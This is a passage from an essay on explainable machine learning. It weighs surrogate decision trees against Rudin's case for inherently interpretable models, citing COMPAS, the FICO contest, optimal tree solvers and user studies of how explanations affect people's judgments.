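An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) studies owners who keep a rule-based model secret but give each person a partial rule that holds for the model without exception. On three credit datasets, these rules had a false positive rate of zero, meaning they never covered a case that the model classified the other way, compared with rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% for LIME's explanations. The guarantee depends on the owner's knowledge of the model, so an outsider who can only send queries cannot obtain it in the same way.

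Rudin argues that a surrogate that always gives the same answer as κ makes the black box unnecessary, because the owner could use the surrogate instead. This argument does not cover people who do not own the system. A regulator or a journalist cannot replace a lender's model, and a hospital that fits a tree to a physician's verdicts may only want to learn how the physician reaches them.

The premise also depends on a perfect surrogate being readable. Exact trees for counting rules or random forests can be far too large to read, in which case the owner gains nothing by replacing the black box with the tree.

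Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated to understand from those that are merely secret, and suggests that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. For secret models, Rudin proposes regulation. One proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Neither proposal helps an auditor who has to examine a secret system before such rules exist.

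**Interpretable models are often just as accurate.** The argument depends mostly on this premise, because if it holds, the owner rarely needs a black box. Rudin applies it mainly to data with meaningful features, such as age or income, and offers COMPAS as the main example. Three rules based on age, sex and the number of prior offences had error rates similar to COMPAS on data from one Florida county. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake, so COMPAS may be less reliable in use than in tests. In a 2018 contest by the scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes. Rudin extends the premise to images, citing neural networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training images. These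 networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they came from.

Rudin suspects that such results are common because many different models fit a finite dataset about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. Vidal and Ferry likewise wrote in 2026 that many real tasks rarely have a single best model. This also counts against surrogates, because if models that predict equally well can rely on different features, a tree that predicts nearly the same answers as κ may rely on different features from κ.

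Finding the best small tree used to be a serious obstacle, but it is getting easier. On a dataset of news articles, PRAXIS found an optimal tree in under three minutes, while an earlier exact solver needed more than 20 hours. However, even the best small tree can be less accurate than a black box.

In Lu and Lee's 2025 results, the accuracy gap between simpler models and random forests was large on one dataset and small on another. On the Boston house prices, the mean squared error on test data was 24.9 for an ordinary decision tree, 23.2 for linear regression and 10.9 for the random forest. On survival after a heart attack, a standard statistical model scored 0.766 and a forest 0.797, where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients' risks. The housing comparison is not decisive, since it included neither optimal trees nor the additive models that did well in the FICO contest. It does show that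 we can't assume an interpretable model will match a black box on a new dataset without testing it.

A surrogate tree is not a substitute for the interpretable model that Rudin recommends, because a faithful surrogate can be less accurate than a simple model trained on the true outcomes, as in Eshbaugh's insurance example. An owner who intends to replace the black box should fit the readable model to those outcomes and judge it by its accuracy.

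### What explanations do for the people who read them

Whether a surrogate helps depends partly on its readers. One way to measure their understanding is to ask them to predict what the black box will do with a new input. In the image-classifier experiment described earlier, participants did this better with trees than with linear models. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five methods on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in very few cases, one of which was LIME on tabular data. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations had helped them, so high ratings are weak evidence that a surrogate works.

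Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

Perfect faithfulness does not remove this danger. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. Participants who saw a formula with two features were best at predicting the model's estimates. But those who saw the formula were worse than those who saw only the output at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments,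 perhaps because they had too much information to take in. This is a problem for Rudin's proposal as well as for surrogates, because the formula they saw was the model itself.

None of these three studies tested a global surrogate tree. A bank could test one by giving the tree to some loan officers and only a sample of past decisions to others, then asking both groups to predict how κ will classify new applicants. The test should include applicants whom σ and κ classify differently, because officers who trust the tree will predict those cases wrongly.
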